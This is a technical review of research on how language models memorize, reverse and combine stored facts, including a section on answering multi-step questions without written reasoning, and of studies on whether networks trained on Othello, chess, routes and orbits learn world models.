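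Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. At that rate, the facts about 100,000 people would fit in about 3 million parameters. The model that scored 9.7 percent had about 40 times as many, so lack of space can't explain its failure.

The estimate depends on several conditions:

- Training has to present each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 presentations, capacity falls to about 1 bit per parameter.
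- Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 makes almost no difference, but storing it in 4 bits reduces capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.
- Useless text can do much more harm. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. A special marker at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two.

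A model can store facts without being able to use them. Models trained on a single fixed biography per person also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, although Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier work had found such facts almost impossible to extract. Allen-Zhu and Li also estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. This estimate is much less certain than the laboratory figure, because it relies on a guess that about 20 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, and on training that presents even obscure facts often enough.

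### How facts build up during training

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a similar model throughout training. They continually generated new biographies and tested the model on each person using wordings it had never seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating memorized sentences.

The model quickly learned which values each attribute can take, such as the list of universities, but not who attended which. Its performance then plateaued before it began to learn facts about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

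During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to the person's name, which it must do to predict an attribute. Until this attention develops, prediction errors do little to change what the model stores about the name. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

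When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter because the model had more chances to learn that attributes belong to names, but the model then learned about the rarer people slowly. A moderate imbalance shortened the plateau most, and extreme imbalance lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people.

Varying how often the model saw each person during training worked better than any fixed set of frequencies. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on a small group first and then on all 128,000 people equally, and it reached 95 percent accuracy. To check whether concentrating on fewer people explained the gain, they trained another model on only 83,000 people. It learned almost everything about them, but that was just 63 percent of the facts about the full population. The advantage of repetition early in training may partly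 explain why the celebrities in Allen-Zhu and Li's data helped the model retrieve facts about other people.

As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who had never appeared in training. Its confidence was still lower for these people than for those it had been trained on, so it could help identify invented answers.

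When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on biographies of new people, its performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Including some of the old biographies helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

The model's attention patterns barely changed during the collapse, and a small network without attention behaved the same way, so the damage seems to occur in the layers that store the facts. Further training on people the model had seen only rarely did not cause a collapse and raised accuracy on them from about 50 to nearly 70 percent. Most of these experiments used a single random seed, but the main pattern of learning held across five.

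### The reversal curse

Allen-Zhu and Li's manipulation experiments also included reverse search, in which the question gives the attributes and asks for the name. Their models scored close to zero, even when the question listed every attribute and asked only for a first name, and even when training had included similar questions about other people from the start. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some attributes before the name.

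Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same problem at about the same time and named it in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. After training on sentences that put the description first, as this one does, the model supplied the name 96.7 percent of the time when prompted with the description. After training on sentences that put the name first, it almost never did, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

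A simple explanation is that learning to predict the next token in "A is B" trains a model to produce B after A, but not A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. In that model, training in one direction updates the weights that lead from A to B but leaves those from B to A at zero, so the right name scores no higher than any wrong one. This matches what Berglund and colleagues observed.

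They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text presented each fact in each order.

One remedy, tested by Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, is to train models on every passage both forward and backward, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This made the models much better at recalling facts in the reverse direction, but it did so by adding that direction to the training data.

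### Latent learning in rats and networks

Models can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt. Given "Plato taught Aristotle", a model can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that the reversal curse is one case of a wider difference between information in the context and information in the weights.

Lampinen and colleagues draw a comparison with experiments on rats that began in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they went quickly to the food or water. They had learned where it was before they had any use for it, which psychologists call latent learning. Lampinen and colleagues argue that networks usually store information in a form suited to the task they are training on, and so can't use it later for a sufficiently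 different task.

In one test, transformers were trained from scratch on statements about 1,000 invented entities. The training data contained 20,000 statements in one direction and the reverse of all but 200 of them. The models had plenty of evidence that the relations could be reversed, and they could reverse a new statement when it was in the context. But their accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was close to zero. They had learned the general rule but could not apply it to facts stored in their weights.

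The same thing happened with invented codes. Each code replaced 40 symbols with others, and the training data included every code's full definition. For some codes, certain symbols never appeared in the training examples of encoded messages. A model could recite the definition, and could encode those symbols if the definition was in its context, but otherwise it almost always failed to encode them.

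Lampinen and colleagues then gave the models something like episodic memory, the memory of particular events. Before each question, the researchers placed the relevant training document in the context, along with some irrelevant ones. The models now answered most of the reversal and code questions. But they benefited only if their training had included documents in which they could practice using nearby information. Without these, accuracy on the missing reversals was about 12 percent.

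The comparison with rats is helpful but incomplete. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for episodic memory, impairs some kinds of latent learning in rats but not others, so rats may have several ways of learning latently. The researchers also chose the relevant document for the model, whereas an animal has to find the right memory itself. In a version of the maze task, agents with retrieved memories did better than those without, but still did much worse than on goals they had trained to reach.

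A model doesn't always need to reverse a fact to succeed on a reversal test, either. In another of the group's datasets, similar entities shared many properties, just as most birds have wings, and ordinary models did fairly well on reversals. Accuracy fell when the researchers chose wrong answers that shared those properties with the right one. As in the animal experiments, learned associations had been enough to find many of the right answers.

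Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used the same 1,000 entities to study training methods that avoid the reversal curse. One method hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to fill them in using the words on both sides. Another gives an ordinary model a sentence with a gap, followed by the complete sentence. Both brought accuracy on the missing reversals to about 100 percent. But accuracy fell to zero when they never hid the first entity. The model had to practice predicting the first entity from the second, even if the sentence always put them in that order.

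They then looked for a shared representation of each fact and its reverse, and found none. The two were far apart in the model's internal activity, and a simple probe found nothing distinctive about the step from one to the other. The model seems to have stored two separate facts, although the probe could have missed a more complex connection.

### Reversal in recent models

In models released in 2025, the gap between recalling facts in their original direction and in reverse is much smaller than in the laboratory. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the passage leading up to the fact and asking it to complete the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning, it recalled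 82.9 percent of its stored facts in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse.

This doesn't show that GPT-5 learned to reverse facts, because its training data may have included both directions. Well-known facts appear on the web in many wordings and orders. No one has reported a controlled test at that scale in which the reverse was known to be missing from the training data.

Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and merely have trouble recalling it. But a model that had stored only the association from A to B could also answer correctly. If the question gives B and one of the options is A, the model can start from A and recall that it goes with B.

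Reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5's gap between directions from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning helps a model find facts it has stored. Reasoning could help in the same way as the multiple-choice options if the model writes down possible answers and checks each one in the direction it learned. Allen-Zhu and Li described a different method, in which GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the text for the new number. This was possible because verse numbers appear both before and after verses in the training text.

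Such methods depend on the model finding a useful intermediate step. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) argues that reasoning helps a model use information already available to it, but doesn't guarantee that the model will retrieve a fact from its weights when asked a reverse question. If the question is about an obscure person, with no verse number or short list of candidates to work from, the model may have nothing to check.

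## Combining stored facts without writing out the steps

Some questions require a model to combine two stored facts. Suppose one passage in a model's training text states that Ada Quill works for Norbeck Mills and another states that Norbeck Mills is in Tarrow, but no passage mentions Quill and Tarrow together. To say which city Quill works in, the model has to recall her employer and then the employer's city. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call the entity linking the two facts, here Norbeck Mills, the bridge. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies stated each person's work city outright, so one fact was enough.

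A model that can reason in writing writes "Norbeck Mills" first, and with that name in its context, it only has to recall one more fact. If the model must answer at once, it has to recall both facts within its layers. Safety researchers want to know how well models can do this, because they can't monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

### Memorizing first, generalizing much later

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on a random network of invented facts. The network held 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. Each fact linked one entity to another through one of 200 relations. A two-step question consisted of three tokens, equivalent to "Quill", "employer" and "city", and the model had to predict the fourth.

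The training data contained all 40,000 single facts, along with derived facts, which are two-step questions with their answers. The researchers built the derived facts from only 95 percent of the single facts. In the main experiment, there were 7.2 derived facts for each of those single facts, or about 274,000 in total, roughly 38 percent of the possible combinations.

The first test used combinations missing from training, although each of the two facts in a combination had been used in other derived facts. The second test combined facts from the remaining 5 percent, which the model had seen only on their own.

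The model fit its training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 training steps. Until then, it had not scored above 9.2 percent on the first test. The researchers kept training, and the score approached 100 percent after about 50 times as many steps. This delayed generalization is known as grokking. The model still scored zero on the second test after 2 million steps.

The model generalized sooner when the training data contained more derived facts per single fact. With 18 derived facts per single fact, it reached 96.7 percent on the first test before it had finished fitting the training data. This was an easier test, though, because the training data covered about 95 percent of the possible combinations. Adding entities without changing the ratio made no real difference, and larger models followed the same pattern in fewer training steps.

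Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each solution has to store. A model that memorizes everything must store the 40,000 single facts and the 274,000 derived ones. A model that looks up two facts in turn needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000. Models learn to memorize sooner, but weight decay, the penalty on large weights, gradually shifts them toward the solution that stores less. With 18 derived facts per single fact, memorizing would require storing about 724,000 facts, while looking up two facts in turn would still require no more than 80,000. Generalization came sooner with a stronger penalty, which is consistent with this explanation.

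### Why the second fact is out of reach

Wang and colleagues used two methods, the logit lens and causal tracing, to study how the trained model found its answers. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activity from an earlier layer, which shows the token that this activity most resembles. For causal tracing, they replaced the activity at one point in the model with activity from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed.

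In the Quill example, the first five layers look up her employer. By layer 5, the activity at the "employer" token represents the bridge, Norbeck Mills, while that at the "city" token still represents the request for a city. The last three layers use both to look up the city, Tarrow. The model already represented the bridge when it had only memorized the training data, but changing that representation rarely changed the answer. The bridge came to influence the answer more during the long further training, as the later layers learned the second lookup.

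A transformer normally runs through its layers once, and each layer has its own weights. The last three layers therefore need their own copy of the fact that Norbeck Mills is in Tarrow. Training creates this copy only if some derived fact uses Norbeck Mills's location as its second step. If the location appears only by itself, the model can store it in the early layers, and nothing in training leads it to store a second copy later. By the time the model has identified Norbeck Mills, it has already passed the layers that hold the city. In the second test, the model still represented the correct bridge at layer 5, so only the second lookup failed.

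### Why comparison succeeds

The same kind of model passed both tests when the task was to compare two entities, for example to say whether one person was younger than, older than or the same age as another. Again it generalized only long after memorizing its training data. In this task, neither lookup depends on the result of the other, so the early layers retrieve both ages at the same time, one at each person's token, and the later layers compare them. The model can store all the ages in the early layers, so it can retrieve an age that no training comparison used as easily as any other.

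Allen-Zhu and Li's models did barely better than guessing when they compared majors directly. Wang and colleagues' models may have done better because their attributes had only 20 possible values, compared with 100 majors, or because they trained far past the point of memorization.

In a harder version, the training data left out some entities' attribute values and gave only comparisons between those entities and others. The model compared pairs of these entities with 99.3 percent accuracy. It had worked out most of the missing values, although it was never trained to produce them. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both strong models in 2024, scored at most 37.3 percent with the facts in their prompts, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing.

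### Using the same layers twice

If composition fails because the later layers lack a fact, giving them the same weights as the early layers should help. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share weights with the first four, and the model began to succeed on the second test, though much later than on the first.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied this more fully with looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times before producing a token. A four-layer block failed the second test when it ran once. It succeeded after about 7,000 passes through the training data when it ran twice, and after about 2,000 when it ran four times. An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much computation as a four-layer block run twice, but it never scored above zero. The improvement therefore came from sharing weights rather than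 from additional depth.

Looped models could also follow much longer chains. In a smaller network of facts, a model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 steps, and it could handle 24 steps when it ran more loops during testing. However, too many loops made its answers worse, and the researchers did not find a way to prevent this.

### New facts in a trained circuit

A model that has learned a general rule for combining facts should be able to apply it to any fact it learns later. He, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (January 2026) with transformers that shared weights across layers. They took models that could already combine facts and trained them on 2,000 new facts, some of the old facts, and two-step questions about the old facts only.

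The models could immediately use a new fact as the first step if the second step was an old fact. For example, a model that had just learned the name of Quill's landlord could identify the city the landlord was in. When the new fact was the second step, the models failed even though they found the correct bridge. A model that had just learned who founded Norbeck Mills could not identify the founder of Quill's employer.

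Sharing weights therefore removes only part of the difficulty, possibly because the model learned the founder from inputs containing the token for Norbeck Mills, whereas in the two-step question the company is represented only in the model's internal activity. Whatever the reason, the models had not learned a rule that applied to every fact they stored.

A late rise in accuracy is also weak evidence that a model is combining facts as intended. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, the training data used the held-out facts as second steps but never as first steps. Accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the researchers could not find the bridge in the model's middle layers, and the model failed to combine new facts with old ones. When the training data used the held-out facts in both positions, the bridge appeared, and the model needed about 300,000 training steps instead of a million.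 Long training therefore seems to make up for a shortage of examples, and a model with enough examples may not need it.

### The two-hop curse

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, looked for the same limit in larger models. An earlier version of their paper called it the "two-hop curse". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on invented facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The training data included two-step questions and answers about 450 couples, and they tested the models on 243 others. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-step questions when they could reason in writing, but they performed at chance when they had to answer immediately.

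The position of the facts in the layers can't be the whole explanation. If it were, a model that stored facts at random positions would succeed about half the time, because the facts would be in the right order about that often. The researchers also forced Llama to learn the marriages in its first 12 layers and the birthplaces in the next 12, and it still failed to combine them.

The models did better in some easier conditions. Llama could combine two invented facts if they had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also correctly answered about 20 percent of questions in which the first fact was invented and the second was real, such as who created a fictional person's favorite programming language. The researchers found this surprising, but He and colleagues later saw the same pattern in small models, where a newly learned fact worked as the first step but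 not the second. A real fact from pretraining may already be stored in a form that the second step can use.

Balesni and colleagues suggested that a model represents the bridge differently when it is about to output the name than when it has read the name and needs to look something up. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides good evidence for this. Shi fine-tuned models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models recalled the new facts at least 97 percent of the time but answered only about 30 percent of the two-step questions correctly.

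Shi then replaced the internal activity at the phrase describing the country with the activity the original model produced when it was given the country's name. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from less than 30 percent to about 55 percent, with smaller gains in two other models. Adding a similar target to the fine-tuning brought Qwen2.5-7B to 71 percent on the full test, compared with 54 percent on the same chains with its original facts. The second facts were real and the models had already learned them, so the experiment doesn't show whether this method would work for two invented facts.

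### Frontier models answering at once

Researchers usually test frontier models on real facts, so a model may be able to answer correctly with a single lookup instead of combining facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States", which is correct, because her name and that country often appear together.

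Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, made such shortcuts less likely by linking unrelated facts through numbers. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. Greenblatt published these results on January 1, 2026:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
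|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse than Opus 4. Missing knowledge explains few of the errors, at least for Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7 percent of the single steps correctly, and 96.8 percent of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

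For Gemini and Opus 4, the scores in the table come from prompts that ended with the numbers 1 to 300. The numbers add no useful information, but they give the model more tokens over which to compute. Without the numbers, Gemini's scores were 46 and 18 percent. Users can't turn off Gemini's written reasoning, so Greenblatt prompted it to answer immediately and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning could still have been hidden, and Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10 percent chance that this had greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

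In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts, running each prompt at least 20 times. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. In one prompt, the model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time, and Sol was right 30 percent of the time. A harder version identified Belgrade only as the national capital farthest down the Danube, so the model also had to recall the capitals on the river. Astra was right 70 percent of the time on that version, and Sol was never right. When the chain of facts started from Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score fell to 20 percent.

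Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps and Sol two or three. The models are unlikely to have memorized the answers because the questions were new, but Subramani used only a few questions and chose them informally. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that Astra followed chains of up to ten steps without error on another test, which seems to supply the links in the prompt. GPT-5.5 had scored 63 percent on that test. It measures how well a model follows links, but probably not how well it retrieves stored facts.

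### Does the small-model limit still apply?

These results show that some language models can combine stored facts without writing out the steps. But Wang and colleagues' second test used facts that never appeared in a combination during training, and nobody outside the companies can identify such facts for Gemini or Astra. The training data probably never linked Tesla's age to an element, but it may have included many sentences that identify an element indirectly and then name it. Those sentences would train the model to use the fact about the element as a second step. Greenblatt's questions are therefore closer to Wang and colleagues' first test, which small transformers also passed.

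Astra's design may also let it avoid the limit. Fortune (2026) reported on September 3 that Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki responded that Astra's hidden computation is not much deeper than GPT-4's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. Looping could still be the cause, because in Kohli and colleagues' experiment a looped model succeeded where an ordinary model of equal depth failed. Subramani also suspects that looping helps by giving the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. But Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, points out that making an ordinary model larger can also let it do more computation without writing out the steps. Astra and Sol may differ in size and training data as well as design, so comparing them can't show how much looping contributed.

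A direct test would be to plant invented facts in a large model's pretraining text, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did with test questions. Some facts would appear only by themselves, and others would also appear as the second step of a combination. If the model could answer new two-step questions only with facts from the second group, the limit seen in small models would still apply to it.

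## Board games and the question of learned rules

The transformers in He and colleagues' study could combine many stored facts, but they had not learned a rule that worked for every fact. Board games let researchers study this difference more closely, because all the rules are known and every correct answer can be computed. Researchers have trained networks from scratch on lists of moves to find out whether the networks learn the rules or only patterns that usually produce a legal move.

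### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the center. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own color, and the trapped discs then change color. A program can generate millions of legal games and work out the exact board after any sequence of moves. There are far too many possible games for a network to memorize.

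Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in Othello. Its input was only a list of move names such as C4, with one possible name for each of the 60 squares that start empty. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but a disc's color depends on every flip since a player placed it.

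Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. They then checked whether each version's most probable next move was legal in games outside its training data. The version trained on random games predicted an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time and the one trained on championship games 5.17 percent, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. The championship version had far fewer examples, and expert players avoid many legal moves, so this comparison can't show which difference raised its error rate.

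To test transfer, the researchers trained another network on 20 million random games that never opened with C5, one of the first player's four possible opening moves. This withheld a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so it can't have been reproducing memorized games.

However, the test is less demanding than it looks. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, games with different openings can later reach the same board position. The lines of discs that make moves legal in the games left out of training almost certainly occur in the training games too. A network that had learned a separate rule for each line would therefore pass as easily as one that had learned the general rule.

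### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to identify whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, the simplest kind, got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27 percent they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7 percent wrong, compared with about 25 percent on an untrained network.

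*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes work well when discs are labeled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The change raised the probes' accuracy from about 75 percent to as much as 99.6 percent. The same network predicts moves for both players, so a black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next. The new labels also suit the task because they make the rule for legal moves identical for both players.

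To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its internal activity partway through a prediction until the probe's output showed one disc had changed color. The list of moves stayed the same. If the network uses this internal board to choose moves, its predictions should now fit the altered board.

When the researchers altered the network's internal board, its predictions changed to match. They counted an error whenever the network's top predictions included an illegal move or left out a legal one. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position after the change, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. In a second set of 1,000 cases, where the altered boards could never arise in a legal game, the average was 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the network's activity. These interventions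 are much stronger evidence than the probes alone because they show that the internal board affects the choice of move.

The network may not rely only on its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes could first read the whole board. Simpler clues may be enough when few empty squares are left. But editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the network seems to use both.

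### A collection of local rules

Othello-GPT can't track a whole game as a person would, by updating the board after every move. Each update depends on the one before it, and the network has only eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it must compute the board in some other way.

In 2024, a group of researchers studied the inner workings of Othello-GPT. Their best guess was that it relies on many independent local rules. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the network toward treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's, which is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The neuron does not respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

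Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Single neurons in three of the layers matched about 75 percent of the 1,036 relevant patterns almost perfectly. Some neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which is useful because corners and edges tend to become legal late. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* considers the related idea that single neurons apply rules for which discs flip, with each rule specific to a square, a direction and a number of discs.

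These findings are compatible with the evidence for an internal board, since the network may compute the board using local rules. They are evidence against the idea that the network has one general rule for trapping discs. But the 2024 researchers couldn't rule out that it had such a rule as well, and switching off the pattern neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by only about 1.5 percent on average.

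### Do different histories lead to the same state?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that checking one move at a time can miss serious errors, because very different positions often allow the same next moves. They illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into columns until the board is full. The table shows a smaller example with two columns that each hold three discs.

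| Moves so far | Discs in left and right columns | Legal next moves | Is "left, left" legal next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 1 and 1 | Left or right | Yes |
| Right, left | 1 and 1 | Left or right | Yes |
| Left, left | 2 and 0 | Left or right | No |

The first two histories lead to the same state, so a network should allow the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues call this "compression". The third history leads to a different state, so a network should allow "left, left" after the first history but not after the third. They call this "distinction".

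A network that ignored the board and always allowed both columns would pass the compression test, because it treats all histories alike, but would fail the distinction test. Checking only the next move would not reveal the problem in any of these three positions. On a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, such a network would choose a legal next move in more than 99 percent of states.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to Li and colleagues' Othello networks and to their own transformers, trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. A perfect score is 1.

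| Training data | Compression | Distinction (share of telling continuations recognized) |
|---|---|---|
| Championship Othello games | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Random Othello games | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Shortest routes in Manhattan | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Random routes in Manhattan | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The Manhattan networks chose a legal next turn nearly 100 percent of the time, and probes could identify the current intersection in more than 90 percent of cases. But when the researchers drew the map implied by one network's routes, it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

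The scores depend partly on a cutoff, because a continuation counted as allowed only if the network gave every step a probability above 1 percent. A network trained on expert games might give a legal but foolish move a lower probability than that. With a cutoff of one in a million, the network trained on random routes scored 0.99 on compression, but its distinction score fell to 0.11.

A simpler test avoids the cutoff. The researchers replaced some of the network's chosen moves with random legal ones and checked whether it kept making legal moves. When they replaced 1 percent of moves, the championship network's share of fully legal games fell from 100 to 66 percent. When they replaced 10 percent, the share fell to 5 percent. The network trained on random games stayed at 97 percent or higher even when they replaced half the moves.

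The Othello network with the best evidence for an internal board also passed the coherence tests. It seems to rely on local rules, which suggests that a large enough collection of such rules can behave coherently. In Manhattan, training on random routes also produced better results than training on the shortest routes, perhaps because random routes reach each intersection in more ways. But there were also far more of them, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

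### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Kepler could predict planetary orbits from the fact that they are ellipses, but Newton's law of gravitation also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. They fine-tuned a trained network on a small amount of data about a new quantity that depends on the same underlying state. A network that already represents that state should make sensible predictions of the new quantity in other cases.

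They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program instead found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One depended on a single mass and left out distance. When given the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

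Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure partly to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so before training, the representations of neighboring bins were no more alike than those of any other two. Even after training, the best linear prediction of position from the token representations explained only 86 percent of the variation. A network that represents distance poorly will have trouble learning a law that depends on distance.

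Liu and colleagues gave transformers continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would do less damage. With a long record of past positions, the transformers learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When the researchers limited the record to the most recent positions, the transformers' internal activity represented forces. This limit built in part of Newton's law, under which the next position depends only on the last two if the time steps are small. Predicting a sequence can therefore lead a network to a physical law, but accurate prediction doesn't ensure it, because a network with a long record can predict accurately by fitting an ellipse.

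Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network trained on Othello games to output the full board. It often got discs wrong, but the board it produced frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. They conclude that such networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues' probes, however, recovered nearly every square from Othello-GPT, so networks may differ in how much of the board they keep.

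### Chess opponents that look for mistakes

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for mistakes more aggressively. They trained 24 chess networks from scratch, using six sets of games and four training methods. The networks trained on the larger sets chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time. Each network then played against a program that picked the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply.

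None of the networks was reliable. Against networks given ordinary next-token training, the program forced an illegal move in 97 percent of games when the network had been trained on 10 million random games, and in just under 40 percent when it had been trained on 16 million games between people. When the games began with 60 random legal moves, the program's success rate against the second network rose to 86 percent. That network had apparently done better because the earlier games stayed close to the kinds of position in its training data.

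Many of the networks also became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't represent the board independently of the length of the game. Another explanation is that networks of this type learn a separate marker for each place in a text, and training never adjusted the markers past that point. The failure may therefore reveal little about what the networks learned about chess.

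Balogh and Jelasity also used an opponent that tried to confuse the network's board probe. When this opponent led one of the networks trained on the larger sets to make an illegal move, the board read by the probe usually still showed that the move was illegal. The network therefore had the information it needed to avoid the move but did not use it. However, these probes read only the last layer, by which point the network may have finished using the board. Nanda and colleagues' interventions on Othello-GPT changed every layer.

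Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, reached a more favorable conclusion. Their 270-million-parameter network consistently chose legal moves in positions very different from its training data. It also partly adapted its strategy to Chess960, a version of chess with shuffled starting positions. The two studies are compatible, because a network can handle most unfamiliar positions and still fail on those an opponent chooses to exploit the network's weaknesses.

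### Other networks and other rules

The Othello results don't depend on a single model design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They started each model from both pretrained and random weights, and pretraining often didn't help. Only the runs from random weights count as controlled rearing. The models learned to play and learned the layout of the board, and their learned features were very similar. The models did worse when they had to predict two moves. Learning the layout is also a smaller achievement than tracking the color of every disc.

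In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on two games at once. One network learned ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the two outermost trapped discs change color. Both games have the same conditions for a legal move, but the same moves can produce different boards.

This network predicted moves almost as well as networks trained on one game. It represented the board in much the same way for both games, and researchers could edit its representation of the board in one game using directions from a probe trained on the other. The representations diverged mainly for squares where the two games were likely to differ.

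A small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers tracked which game the moves came from. To test their role, Chawla and colleagues used openings that fit both games and measured how the model divided probability between moves legal only in ordinary Othello and moves legal only in the variant. The ordinary Othello moves initially received 48 percent of this probability. Steering the components toward ordinary Othello raised the share to 68 percent, and steering them toward the variant lowered it to 1 percent.

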